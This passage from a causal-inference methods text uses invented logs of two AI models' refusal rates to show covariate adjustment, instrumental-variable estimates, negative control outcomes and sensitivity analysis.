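Following the last column minimizes the average bias across the two possibilities. For a covariate that predicts treatment weakly or moderately, the analyst should adjust unless there is good evidence that it is an instrument. This supports the advice of Myers and colleagues to put confounding first. For a covariate that nearly determines which model answers, a one-in-three chance that it is an instrument is enough reason to leave it out. The calculation doesn't apply if the biases might offset each other.

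*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives another reason to adjust generously. Software that searches a diagram for a set of covariates that removes all confounding may reject the set chosen by VanderWeele's revised rule when the diagram includes an unmeasured confounder. Diagrams for observational studies should nearly always include one, so rejecting the set for that reason could be unwise, because covariates that remove most of the bias are still worth using.

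### Running the analysis with and without a covariate

Many analysts report their estimates with and without a doubtful covariate. In the product-default example, where the models are identical and the true gap is zero, adjusting for the topic label alone gives a gap of 4.5 points, and adjusting for the default as well gives 7.6. From these two estimates, an analyst can tell that the default matters, but not that 4.5 is closer to the truth or that both are wrong.

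Agreement between estimates can also mislead. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, simulated 300 datasets with a true effect of 0.5 and five covariates: a confounder, a cause of the outcome only, a collider, a variable on the path from treatment to outcome, and an instrument. He ran a regression on each dataset with each of the 32 possible combinations of covariates. Every estimate was positive and 98.7% were statistically significant, but the average estimate was 0.50, 0.39, 0.20 or 0.09, depending on whether the analyst mistook neither, one or both of the collider and the variable on the path for confounders. In another simulation, an unmeasured confounder shifted the estimates by 0.20 even under an otherwise correct diagram, and comparing the regressions did not reveal it.

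Okubo recommends writing down the rival diagrams, running only the regressions that each one permits, and reporting the results separately. He applied this to data on a job-training programme, where estimates of the effect on earnings ranged from about −$8,500 to +$1,700. The negative estimates came from regressions that left out earlier earnings. Regressions permitted by diagrams that treat earlier earnings as a confounder gave estimates near $1,000. Settling the dispute took outside evidence from an experimental benchmark, which was compatible with those diagrams but not with the regressions that only the alternative permitted.

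### Pearl's instrument test

Comparing the estimates with and without a covariate is more informative if the covariate is a credible instrument, because a change in the estimate then suggests unmeasured confounding. In the product-default example without the topic label, the gap rises from 7.0 to 10.9 points. If the company assigned the default at random, this increase is strong evidence that N and O received different kinds of prompts.

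Model N's refusal rates provide the same evidence. N refuses 24.7% of its prompts from accounts where it is the default and 31.3% from the other accounts. If the instrument were valid and there were no confounding, the two rates would be equal.

Pearl adds that if the estimate doesn't move, there is probably no confounding, apart from rare coincidences. That inference needs a strong instrument. With the weaker default considered earlier, the gap moves by only 0.3 points, which sampling error could easily hide. The test also can't distinguish confounding from a bad instrument, because the estimate could move even with no unmeasured confounder if the default changed refusals directly.

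### The instrumental-variable estimate

The instrumental-variable estimate from the linear model has a simple equivalent for a binary instrument. The analyst compares all prompts from accounts where N is the default with all prompts from the other accounts, whichever model answered them:

instrumental-variable estimate = (difference in refusal rates) / (difference in N's share of prompts).

In the product-default example, 22.5% of prompts end in refusal at both levels of Z. N answers 80% of prompts where it is the default and 20% elsewhere. The estimate is therefore 0 / 0.6 = 0, which is the true value.

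The method also works when the models differ. Suppose N refuses 3 points less often than O on every kind of prompt. The overall refusal rate is then 20.1% where N is the default and 21.9% elsewhere. Dividing the difference of −1.8 points by 0.6 gives −3.0 points, the true difference. The raw comparison gives +4.0 and the adjusted one +7.9, so both wrongly show N refusing more often than O.

The estimate is valid only if the default meets the three conditions that define an instrument:

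- **The default is independent of the unmeasured confounders.** Random assignment ensures this. Assignment by country or past usage doesn't.
- **The default affects refusals only by changing which model answers.** This fails if the default also changes how long the model reasons, or if months of using N have taught people to word their prompts differently.
- **The default changes which model answers.** The log shows that it does, by 60 points.

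To interpret the ratio as an average effect, the analyst needs a further assumption. One option is that the difference between the models is the same for all prompts. Another is that making N the default never leads anyone to use O instead, in which case the estimate applies to the prompts whose model depended on the default (60% of them here). Without such an assumption, the instrument may only put bounds on the effect.

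The estimate can still be more accurate than the raw comparison if the second condition doesn't hold exactly. If the default itself raised refusals by 1 point, the estimate would be off by 1 / 0.6 = 1.7 points. This direct effect would have to reach 4.2 points before the estimate was as far off as the raw comparison. However, the estimate is less precise. With 20,000 independent prompts split evenly between the defaults, its 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points, compared with 1.2 for the raw gap.

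### Negative control outcomes

A negative control outcome is one that the treatment can't have affected, such as the earlier votes in the phone-call study's placebo test. In a usage log, refusals from before N existed could serve this purpose. If O refused 9% of prompts from users who later chose N and 5% from the rest, N can't have caused the 4-point gap.

When N or O is no longer available for replay, the analyst can create another negative control by sending every stored prompt to a third model and comparing its refusal rates on the prompts that N received and the prompts that O received. In the product-default example, suppose the third model also refuses 40% of risky prompts and 5% of the rest. Its refusals then show the same gaps as the log: 7.0 points without adjustment, 4.5 after adjusting for the topic label and 10.9 after adjusting for the default. The true gap is zero because the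 same model received both sets of prompts, so the analyst can see that adjusting for the label makes the sets more alike and adjusting for the default makes them less alike. Okubo lists negative controls among the ways to resolve a dispute between diagrams, and the with-and-without comparison couldn't resolve this one.

The third model must respond to the same features of a prompt as N and O do. If it refused only 22.5% of risky prompts, its gap would be 3.5 points, and subtracting that from the raw comparison would remove only half of the bias. A gap of zero is evidence only against differences that would have affected the third model.

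### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis works out how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. In Pearl's linear model, the bias is the link between U and the treatment multiplied by the effect of U on the outcome. For a binary treatment and confounder, the equivalent is

bias = (share of N's prompts with U = 1 − share of O's prompts with U = 1) × effect of U on refusal.

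This formula is exact if U changes both models' refusal rates by the same amount. In the product-default example, it gives (0.60 − 0.40) × 35 = 7.0 points. If the analyst has adjusted for covariates, both shares are calculated within the same level of those covariates.

In the first invented log, adjusting for whether a prompt was sensitive gave a difference of −2.0 points, so N appeared to refuse less. If the true difference were zero, a hidden confounder would have to account for all −2.0 points. A confounder that raised the refusal rate by 20 points would have to be 10 percentage points less common among N's prompts than among O's, within both the sensitive and the ordinary prompts. One that raised it by 40 points would have to be 5 percentage points less common.

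Cinelli and colleagues suggest judging such numbers against the confounders in the data. Sensitive prompts were 30 percentage points more common for N and raised refusals by an average of 21 points, so they added 6.3 points to the raw gap. A hidden confounder about a third as strong, in the opposite direction, would eliminate N's advantage. Whether such a confounder is plausible depends on who uses N. If N's users also send the riskier prompts within each category, the remaining bias is positive and N's true advantage is larger than 2.0 points.

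The bias also depends on which covariates the analyst has adjusted for. In the product-default example, risky intent is 20 percentage points more common in N's prompts than in O's across the whole log, but 31 points more common among accounts with the same default. An analyst who adjusts for the default but still assumes a 20-point difference will calculate a bias of 7.0 points when the actual bias is 10.9.
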